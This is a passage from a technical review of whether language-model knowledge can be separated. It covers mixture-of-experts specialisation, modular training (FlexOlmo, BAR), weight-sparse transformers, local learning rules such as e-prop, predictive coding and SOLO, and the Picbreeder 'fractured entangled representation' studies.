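To see what experts respond to, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. In the deepest layers they tested, an expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for randomly chosen features.

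They compare these figures with a prediction that an expert specialising in a single domain would have one group. That prediction is too strict, because medicine alone could cover separate groups for anatomy, diseases and procedures, but eleven groups is still a lot for one subject. They also find that experts received text from different sources roughly in proportion to each source's share of the collection. This fits earlier work that *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reviews, in which routing matched human categories only weakly, although some multilingual models had experts that favoured particular languages.

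The picture changes when researchers look inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every expert neuron in six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. A neuron's importance for a domain was

$$\|w\|\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t a_t)^2},$$

where $a_t$ is its activity at token $t$, $p_t$ is the router's weight for its expert, and $w$ contains the weights leading out of the neuron. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of the selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Chance would give 6.25%.

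These domain neurons were concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. On average, 13–23% of experts held more than their expected share of a domain's neurons, and together they contained 66–83% of those neurons. The router also sent these experts more text from that domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. The same experts could use other neurons for other domains, which is why routing statistics alone can make specialisation look weak.

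An MoE uses some experts more for some inputs than for others, but expert boundaries are a poor guide to where knowledge of a subject is stored. Deleting an expert would remove part of the knowledge of several subjects, but not all of it for any of them. Dense models have topic-specific neurons too, and these results don't show that routing creates more of them. As in dense models, the set of topic-specific neurons also depended on the format of the question. When content or language stayed the same, the sets for multiple-choice and open-ended text overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with over 60% within either format.

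### An MoE and a dense model during pretraining

Wang and colleagues followed factual recall through the pretraining of OLMoE-1B-7B and a dense model, OLMo-7B. They used 906 examples of 12 relations, including countries' capitals, the colours inside fruits and the first letters of words. For the correct answer $w$, they scored each neuron by

$$I = \log p(w \mid x + o) - \log p(w \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $o$ is the neuron's contribution to it. In an MoE, $o$ includes the router's weight for the expert. A neuron that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.3 would score $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41.

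They then masked the most important components and measured how often the correct answer stayed among the model's top ten tokens:

| Measure | OLMoE (MoE) | OLMo (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top 1% of MLP neurons at consecutive checkpoints, steps 100,000–600,000 | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| Share of increases in importance that went to the top 1% of MLP neurons | 48.9% | 26.4% |
| Average correlation between checkpoints in the importance of MLP layers | 0.97 | 0.54 |
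| Loss of recall after masking the most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Loss after masking the ten most important heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Loss after masking the top 1% of MLP neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsity gives a model a stable core early in training and distributes its knowledge more widely. People who expect each expert to hold its own facts might have predicted the opposite. The masking result is striking, especially for attention, because masking ten heads removes about 4% of OLMoE's heads but only 1% of OLMo's.

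However, an average loss of 35.5% doesn't show that individual facts are distributed, because every kind of fact could have become somewhat harder to recall, or about a third of the facts could have vanished while the others survived. A model that kept separate facts in separate experts could also withstand the loss of a few important neurons, since most facts wouldn't depend on them. Masking attention heads can't show whether experts store facts separately, because all the experts share those heads. Tests on single facts, like those described earlier for dense models, would be more informative.

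OLMoE's design partly explains the concentration figure. For each token, seven eighths of the model's expert neurons are switched off. The top 1% of all its neurons can therefore make up as much as 8% of those in use, so it is less surprising that they account for nearly half the gains.

The comparison also involves only two models, which differ in more than sparsity. OLMoE had half as many layers as the dense model, was trained on twice as many tokens by the end, and had a higher share of code and mathematics in its data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data. Training an MoE and a dense model on identical text would show how much of the contrast comes from routing.

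"Early consolidation" describes layers and whole experts better than neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons in OLMoE and two other model families kept changing during pretraining, even when the ranking of experts looked stable. Wang's figures are compatible with this. By the end of OLMoE's training, the overlap between the top neurons at consecutive checkpoints had risen to 44.2%. Overlap here is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so about 39% of the top neurons were still being replaced from one checkpoint to the next.

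### FlexOlmo: one expert for each dataset

Developers can make each expert match a subject by training the experts separately. This resembles the modules assigned by data label, except that the experts never train together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model, designed for organisations that want to contribute to a shared system without handing over their data.

They started with a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. For each private dataset, the procedure was:

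1. Copy the public model's MLPs to make a two-expert MoE.
2. Freeze the original expert and the attention layers, then train the copy on the private data. Also train a vector that the router uses to recognise text suited to the new expert.
3. Combine all the new experts with the public one, and stack their vectors to form the router's matrix.

The frozen public expert is essential because it keeps the separately trained experts compatible. Shi and colleagues tested the method with mathematics, code and educational text:

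| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate experts without training alongside the public expert | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo without further router training | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained MoE, twice the compute and all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat a jointly trained model that used the same compute, but scored 3.7 points lower than a joint model trained on all the data. Training the parts separately lowers performance modestly, though by more than the first comparison suggests.

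In a version with seven private datasets, removing the news expert made the model worse at generating news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. This removed every weight that had been trained on the news dataset. As with deleted modules, though, the model may retain facts from the news articles that also appear in its other training text.

### Separate experts after pretraining

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to extend this approach to post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter assistant and kept its original MLPs as a fifth, frozen expert.

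Freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. Tool use requires special tokens that the model hasn't seen before. With the embeddings and output matrix frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool-use training. With those layers unfrozen, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until attention and the other shared layers were unfrozen too. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which MLPs can hold, while post-training changes broader behaviour.

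Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages. It keeps them frozen during continued pretraining on domain text, trains the embeddings and output matrix during supervised fine-tuning, and trains everything except the original expert during reinforcement learning. It then averages the different versions of the shared layers and trains only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data.

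The combined model scored 49.1 on average over seven categories. Retraining a dense model on all the domains together scored 47.8 without the continued pretraining stage and 50.5 with it. Averaging separate dense models after that stage gave a nearly useless model that scored 6.5. Separately trained weights can conflict, but a router can avoid much of the damage by keeping most of them apart.

Replacing one domain's expert also had little effect on the other domains. A better code expert raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 1.9 points. If every domain takes one unit of training, adding ten of them one at a time takes ten units with separate experts. Retraining on all the domains so far at each addition takes $1 + 2 + \cdots + 10 = 55$ units. The actual saving is smaller because each expert trains alongside a frozen one, which takes more compute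 than training a dense model, and the router needs retraining after every addition.

Chat got worse, although Morrison and colleagues describe the method as adding domains without degrading existing ones. The original assistant scored 48.9 on chat and the combined model 38.7, compared with 43.9 for retraining without the continued pretraining stage. The experts also aren't very independent when the model runs. The score of 49.1 comes from using all five for every token, and it fell to 48.2 with four and 38.8 with two. Because BAR averages the shared layers, deleting an expert leaves some of its training in them. To remove it fully, developers would have to recompute the average from the other saved models.

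### Does joint training have to cause interference?

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, argue that a single model trained on diverse data faces an unavoidable penalty. Let $p_k$ be the distribution of text in domain $k$, $\lambda_k$ its share of the data, $p_\lambda$ the resulting mixture, and $\pi$ a model. With $D$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another,

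$$\sum_k \lambda_k D(p_k \,\|\, \pi) = D(p_\lambda \,\|\, \pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k D(p_k \,\|\, p_\lambda).$$

The last term, which Cortes and colleagues call interference, doesn't depend on the model. For two equally common domains with no texts in common, it equals one bit per text, however long the text is. This is the added loss from not knowing in advance which kind of text is coming. A language model that recognises computer code after a few words has incurred most of that loss by then.

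The equation also holds for any model, including one that combines separate experts with a router, so it can't establish that separation is better. Cortes and colleagues report that their modular models outperformed joint training in experiments where domains conflicted strongly. The cause would have to be limited capacity or conflicting gradients, which the equation doesn't measure.

### Training with most weights at zero

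Each expert in an MoE still contains dense matrices. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead removed most of the individual connections. Each training step computes ordinary dense gradients, updates the weights with AdamW, then keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to be among those kept. Training starts with a dense model and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

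Because few connections remain, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. Spreading a concept over many neurons then uses up scarce connections.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected components, that could still perform well with all other components frozen at their average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction error.

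The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early MLP layer computes one signal for the presence of an opening quotation mark and another for its type. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Deleting the small circuits severely damaged performance on their tasks, so the model was relying on them.

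Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. One model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did choose the wrong bracket when given one. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to sparse models.

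The separation is still incomplete. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some components in the sparse models serve several purposes, and circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights each had an understandable role, a far larger share than in dense models.

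Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

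The inefficiency of sparse models is a poor measure of how much a language model benefits from entanglement, because chips multiply full blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones and the current training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Better hardware use and training methods could narrow the gap with dense models, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to remain less efficient.

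### What each design separates

| Design | Weights that process a token | Weights that a training step changes | What becomes separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoE | Shared layers and a few experts | Nearly all, over a large batch | Computation for different tokens, and subjects to some extent |
| FlexOlmo | Shared layers and a few experts | One expert and its part of the router | The contribution of each dataset |
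| BAR | Shared layers and up to all five experts | One expert, plus shared layers in later stages | Most of the training for each domain |
| Weight-sparse transformer | All the nonzero weights | The nonzero weights, with occasional replacements | Circuits for simple tasks |

None of these designs gives a single fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, its own removable set of weights. An expert in an ordinary MoE handles too wide a mix of material, and a FlexOlmo expert covers an entire dataset. Weight-sparse models come closest to isolating something as small as a single fact, but Gao and colleagues tested rules of Python, which apply to thousands of examples. They also gave their models a separate dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to memorise those pairs. With so few connections, such a model may not learn rare facts at all.

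## Training without one global gradient

Changing where a network's error signal comes from doesn't by itself separate its knowledge. Language models of up to 2 billion parameters can learn almost as well without passing gradients between their main parts, but the experiments didn't test whether facts interfere less as a result. The networks in this debate with the most cleanly separated knowledge come from a website where people bred pictures, a process that differs from ordinary training in much more than its error signal.

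### Carrying the record forwards in time

A recurrent network updates a running state, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t; W)$, at each step $t$. With BPTT, the training program stores every state until the text ends and then works backwards, because the error signal at each step depends on the signal at the next:

$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t} + \left(\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top}\delta_{t+1},$$

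where $L_t$ is the error at step $t$. For a network of 1,000 neurons and a text of 10,000 tokens, that means keeping 10 million numbers and changing no weights until the last token.

A local rule called e-prop, short for eligibility propagation, avoids the backward pass. Each connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ keeps a trace $e_{ji}^t$, a running record of how that connection has affected neuron $j$ so far. When an error occurs, the rule multiplies the trace by a signal $\ell_j^t$ that tells neuron $j$ about the current output error:

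$$\Delta W_{ji} = -\eta\sum_t \ell_j^t\, e_{ji}^t .$$

Suppose a neuron keeps half of its value from one step to the next and receives the inputs 1, 0 and 0. An error signal of 0.4 arrives at the third step. BPTT passes the error back through the steps as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, then multiplies the last number by the first input to get a gradient of 0.1. E-prop keeps a trace that goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, then multiplies the last number by the error of 0.4 to get the same gradient. The two agree because the neuron affects the error only through its own state. If it also influenced a second neuron that affected the answer later, BPTT would count that path and e-prop would leave it out.

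This approximation does little to reduce interference. If all the neurons decay at the same rate, as in this example, the trace depends only on the sending neuron, so the change to the weight matrix at each step is an outer product of the error signals and a fading sum of past inputs. This has the same form as the backpropagation update $\delta x^\top$, so interference still depends on how much the inputs overlap. The same is true of any rule that multiplies a signal at the receiving neuron by the activity of the sending neuron. A different signal changes $\delta$, but it can reduce the overlap between inputs only indirectly, by leading the network to develop different internal vectors during training.

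E-prop also keeps a global signal, since in its usual form every neuron receives information about the error at the output. It removes the need to propagate errors backward through time between recurrent states, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do anyway.

### Settling activity before changing weights

Predictive coding adjusts the neurons' activity before it changes the weights. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's "energy" is the sum of the squared mismatches. Training fixes the outputs at their correct values and lets the neurons between input and output adjust until the energy is as low as possible. Each weight then changes in response to the mismatch at the neuron it feeds into. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call the general principle prospective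 configuration: the network first infers the activity that learning should produce, then alters its weights to consolidate it. They argue that this order reduces interference.

Suppose a hidden neuron that responds to the Eiffel Tower feeds two outputs, "open today" and "in Paris". The input and all three weights are 1, so both outputs are 1. The tower is closed today, so "open today" should be 0 and "in Paris" should stay at 1.

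Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from it to "open today", each by the step size $\eta$. For a small step, "open today" falls by $2\eta$. "In Paris" was already correct, but it also falls, by $\eta$, because it depends on the same hidden neuron.

With predictive coding, the hidden activity $h$ first settles at the minimum of

$$E = \tfrac12(h-1)^2 + \tfrac12(0-h)^2 + \tfrac12(1-h)^2,$$

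which is at $h = 2/3$. The mismatches then lower the weight into the hidden neuron by $0.33\eta$, lower the weight to "open today" by $0.44\eta$ and raise the weight to "in Paris" by $0.22\eta$. "Open today" falls by $0.78\eta$ and "in Paris" by only $0.11\eta$. The side effect has shrunk from a half of the intended change to a seventh, because the third weight compensates for the drop in the hidden neuron. Predictive coding changed all three weights here and backpropagation changed two, so the denser update did less damage.

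The protection works only if the training example includes the correct value for "in Paris". If the example covers only the opening hours, the "in Paris" output follows the hidden neuron and has no mismatch to correct. The hidden activity settles at 1/2, and "in Paris" falls two thirds as much as "open today", which is slightly worse than under backpropagation. A language model has no target for the Louvre while training on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, so this mechanism gives no obvious reason to expect less interference between separate facts. Larger networks might behave differently, but that would need to be tested.

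According to a review, *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity*, networks of this kind appear to learn faster than those trained with backpropagation, reproduce patterns of brain activity better and do well at problems that animals face, such as learning from context and from rewards. These results are encouraging, but these abilities are very different from recalling a million facts. The settling phase also has to run for every example, which would take a lot of computation at the scale of a language model.

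### Evidence from brains

*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists several good biological reasons to doubt that brains run backpropagation exactly as computers do. For example, backpropagation needs separate phases for responding and learning, and it must store past activity between them. Real neurons also change their activity in response to learning signals, whereas ordinary backpropagation leaves the network's predictions fixed while it computes the gradient.

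The model of cortex in that paper learns continuously, and a setting controls how strongly the learning signal affects its activity. With a weak signal, the model learns much as backpropagation does. With a strong one, its activity moves towards a target, as in prospective configuration. A circuit built from local parts can therefore approximate a global gradient. The fact that brains learn locally is thus weak evidence that they keep their knowledge more separate, since local learning might compute nearly the same update as backpropagation.

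Even if we fully understood the brain's learning rule, comparisons between people and language models would still be confounded. The two also differ in architecture, how many neurons are active at once, the amount and order of their experience, and whether they learn by acting. If people suffer less interference, any of these differences could be the reason.

### SOLO: local errors in billion-parameter models

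A fairer test keeps the transformer and the training text the same and changes only how errors reach the layers. In *SOLO* (September 2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues came close to this by splitting a 24-layer transformer into two or four modules and blocking all gradients between them. They wanted to make training more efficient. In ordinary training, a layer must store its activity until the error has come back through every deeper layer, which uses a lot of memory when developers spread a model over many chips.

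Each module except the last gets a small temporary head, two transformer blocks deep, that predicts the next token from the module's output. The module learns from the head's error. Earlier methods of this kind gave each head its own output matrix, but in SOLO every head uses a read-only copy of the final module's output matrix from the previous training step. Only the error at the end of the whole network can change the original matrix.

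Let $W$ be that output matrix and $\delta$ the error in the final scores. Backpropagation and SOLO send module $k$ these two signals:

$$g_k = M_k^\top W^\top \delta, \qquad \hat g_k = \tau_k J_k^\top \bar W^\top \delta_k .$$

$M_k$ describes how the module's output affects the network's last internal vector, so computing its effect requires going back through all the deeper modules. $J_k$ describes the much shorter path through the head. The head's own error is $\delta_k$, $\bar W$ is the copied matrix, and $\tau_k$ is a learned scale. The two signals have almost the same middle factor, and the other two factors are local.

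Yin and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 15 billion tokens. The table gives their perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and their average accuracy on six tests without any task-specific training:

| Measure | Training method | 340M parameters | 1.3B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Backpropagation | 28.04 | 21.61 | 20.93 |
| Perplexity | SOLO, two modules | 29.05 | 22.29 | 21.57 |
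| Perplexity | SOLO, four modules | 31.19 | 23.59 | 22.21 |
| Accuracy | Backpropagation | 41.5% | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Accuracy | SOLO, two modules | 41.5% | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy | SOLO, four modules | 41.0% | 45.0% | 45.3% |

Accuracy stays within one point of backpropagation throughout, and the perplexity gap narrows as the models grow, from 11.2% to 6.1% with four modules. This is an advance because earlier work on local learning had not pretrained a billion-parameter language model.

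The accuracy figures make the method look slightly better than it is. Every model scored close to chance on two of the six tests, WinoGrande (about 50%) and the harder ARC set (about 25%), so those tests reveal little about training quality. Without them, the accuracy gap for the largest model with four modules roughly doubles, from 0.8 to about 1.6 points. The models were also compared at equal numbers of training tokens, not equal computation, and with two modules the temporary heads add 11–13% to the computation per token. Training used 15 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the number used for Llama 3.1 405B.

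SOLO stops gradients only between modules, and the updates within each module are still dense. With two modules, ordinary backpropagation runs through 12 layers within each. Both modules also learn to predict the same next tokens from the same text. If dense updates and shared internal vectors cause facts to interfere, SOLO leaves nearly all of those causes in place.

SOLO works better than earlier local methods partly because its updates are more like the global ones, which is another reason not to expect much separation. In a 40-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the local and backpropagation gradients was 0.70 with SOLO, 0.52 when each head learned its own output matrix, and 0.32 when each head had a fixed random one. Prediction quality followed the same order.

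Much of the benefit came from giving the modules a common format. When Yin and colleagues rotated the shared output matrix differently for each module, perplexity rose by 13.3 with the simplest heads, although each rotated matrix contained the same information. Even a single random matrix shared by all the heads worked better than separate random ones. FlexOlmo's frozen public expert serves a similar purpose.

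Local training made predictions available earlier in the network. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with four modules, the first module and its head reached a perplexity of 28.20, about as good as the full 340-million-parameter model trained with backpropagation. The locally trained model's early exits gave the same top prediction as the ordinary model's final layer 71–75% of the time. The ordinary model's intermediate layers did so only 16–51% of the time when read through its own output matrix. The heads account for some of this difference, but in the 40-million-parameter model, predictions could be read from module outputs even without the heads. This worked much less well when each head had its own output matrix, so the outputs are readable because the heads share a matrix, not because of local learning in general.

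Even if an early module can give the answer, the fact is not necessarily stored separately. Because the first module has to predict "Paris" without help from deeper layers, the model might store the same fact in several modules. Alternatively, once the first module supplies the answer, the later ones may have little error left to learn from. These possibilities have opposite implications for deleting a fact. The experiments and appendices in *SOLO* cover prediction quality, head design, speed and memory, but they do not test forgetting, editing or which weights a fact depends on.

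### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest claim that ordinary training tangles a network's knowledge comes from work on networks much smaller than large language models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to develop a "fractured entangled representation". Such a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms (fractured), and behaviours that should be independent affect each other (entangled). The opposite, a "unified factored representation", has one mechanism for each concept and keeps different concepts apart.

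Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting any hidden neuron's activity at every pixel also gives a picture, so researchers can see everything the neuron does.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks' weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. One line of descent produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted that network into an ordinary layered one that does exactly the same computation. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights to draw the same skull, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent.

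The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network has no clear symmetry until its output, and its neurons show irregular patches that combine to form a skull.

Changing one weight at a time shows the difference more directly. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swings only the stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture. Where a weight changed the size of the trained apple, it also changed the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to display, but they also published the complete set.

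These results show that two networks with the same outputs need not be equally well organised inside. They are weaker evidence that the trained network can't be edited cleanly. A useful change might need many weights to move together, and a test of single weights would miss it. Kumar and colleagues addressed part of this concern by changing weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation of the coordinates. The evolved skull still changed sensibly and the trained one still broke. But knowledge editing uses directions chosen for the purpose. ROME calculates one for a particular fact, and a random change of the same size to the same matrix wouldn't edit that fact. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an exhaustive study would have to consider all the other rotations.

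### Search, architecture and the gradient

Comparing the skulls also can't show that the gradient is the cause, because the two processes differ in so many ways. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target. They found a symmetrical shape first, then something like a face, and only later a skull, and the network grew along the way. Gradient descent started with the full architecture and optimized directly for the skull image. That image came from an evolved network, so a compact solution is certain to exist, which isn't guaranteed for most pictures.

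In an older experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its pictures as fixed targets, without people guiding the search. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

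Two later studies kept gradient descent and still got tidier networks. In one, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained its other weights, some symmetrical neurons appeared. They also repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The best number of layers depended on the picture.

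Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that could change slightly while an AI model still recognised the object. A weight that does almost nothing passes that test, so a high score is better evidence of robustness than of separate, meaningful parts.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the original hypothesis. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity, and penalised the first network for activity that was hard to reconstruct:

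$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}} .$$

The penalty favours regular patterns, which are easier to compress. Networks trained with it to draw a butterfly had more symmetrical neurons, though not from every random starting point. They also drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

The same penalty helped a two-layer transformer learn division modulo 97. The model trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and was tested on the rest. With the best version of the penalty, it reached 99% accuracy on the test problems after a median of 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 without it. So a more regular organisation can have practical benefits, and gradient descent can produce it. The penalty's gradient passes through the network by ordinary backpropagation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that backpropagation causes the disorder.

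*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to look at the training objective. Many different internal mechanisms can produce the same predictions, so training a model only to predict does little to favor a mechanism whose parts can change independently. The paper reports no experiments. If its argument is right, SOLO wouldn't help, because each SOLO module also learns from prediction errors.

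### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as an analogy for everything a language model can do, with each pixel standing for one possible prompt. Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers correctly, but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers, but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. They also cite studies in which models used collections of narrow rules to do arithmetic or track a board game.

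The behavioural examples are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues ran each of these two comparisons only three times, and all of the models are now old. A failure with words might mean that the model has a second, worse mechanism for replacing items, or that it uses one mechanism in both cases, but its tendency to write grammatical sentences overrides that mechanism. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the model.

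GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers needn't mean better internal organisation, since the trained network's skull also looks perfect. That is fair, but it means good behaviour can't be evidence against the hypothesis, so bad behaviour should be only weak evidence for it.

More data might also reduce the problem. A network that draws one skull gains nothing from learning that skulls are symmetrical, whereas the same regularities recur across millions of a language model's training texts, so the model can save capacity by reusing a mechanism. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could unify some concepts but expect the problem to persist where data is scarce. Sheppard and colleagues find the evidence mixed. They note that language models represent days of the week, colours and counting in simple geometric arrangements, which suggests good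 organisation for common subjects. But they also cite a study in which prompt changes that preserved meaning reduced GPT-5's success at following instructions by 18.3%.

For factual knowledge, the evidence fits the "fractured" half of the hypothesis better than the "entangled" half. Models often use partly different neurons for the same fact in different tasks, and editing a fact often fails to update other facts that follow from it. Both findings suggest that knowledge is split into too many disconnected pieces. But researchers have changed thousands of facts by editing one matrix, with little damage to general skills. That would be surprising if language models were as fragile as the network trained to draw a skull.

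### What each comparison varies

None of these comparisons changes the learning signal alone and then measures interference between facts in a language model:

| Comparison | What differs | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding and backpropagation | The signal, plus a settling phase before each update | Learning speed, animal-like tasks and brain activity |
| SOLO and backpropagation | The signal, plus temporary heads and extra computation | Prediction quality, speed and memory |
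| SOLO and local learning with private output matrices | Only the source of each head's output matrix | Prediction quality and similarity to the global gradient |
| Evolved and gradient-trained pictures | The search method, its goals, the order of learning and the growth of the network | Hidden neurons and the effects of single weights |
| Do and colleagues' picture networks | Depth and wiring, with gradient descent throughout | Hidden neurons and robustness to small changes |
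| Sheppard and colleagues' networks | An added penalty, with backpropagation throughout | Hidden neurons and speed of generalisation |

SOLO is the closest to a clean test, because after training it has the same architecture as the ordinary model, and both learn from the same tokens. A researcher could edit the same thousand facts in both models, or fine-tune both on the same new documents, and compare how many other answers change. If at least as many changed in the SOLO model, that would be good evidence that the global signal is not the cause, at least for modules several layers deep. If fewer changed, repeating the test on a model whose heads have private matrices could show whether the blocked gradients or the shared output matrix made the difference.
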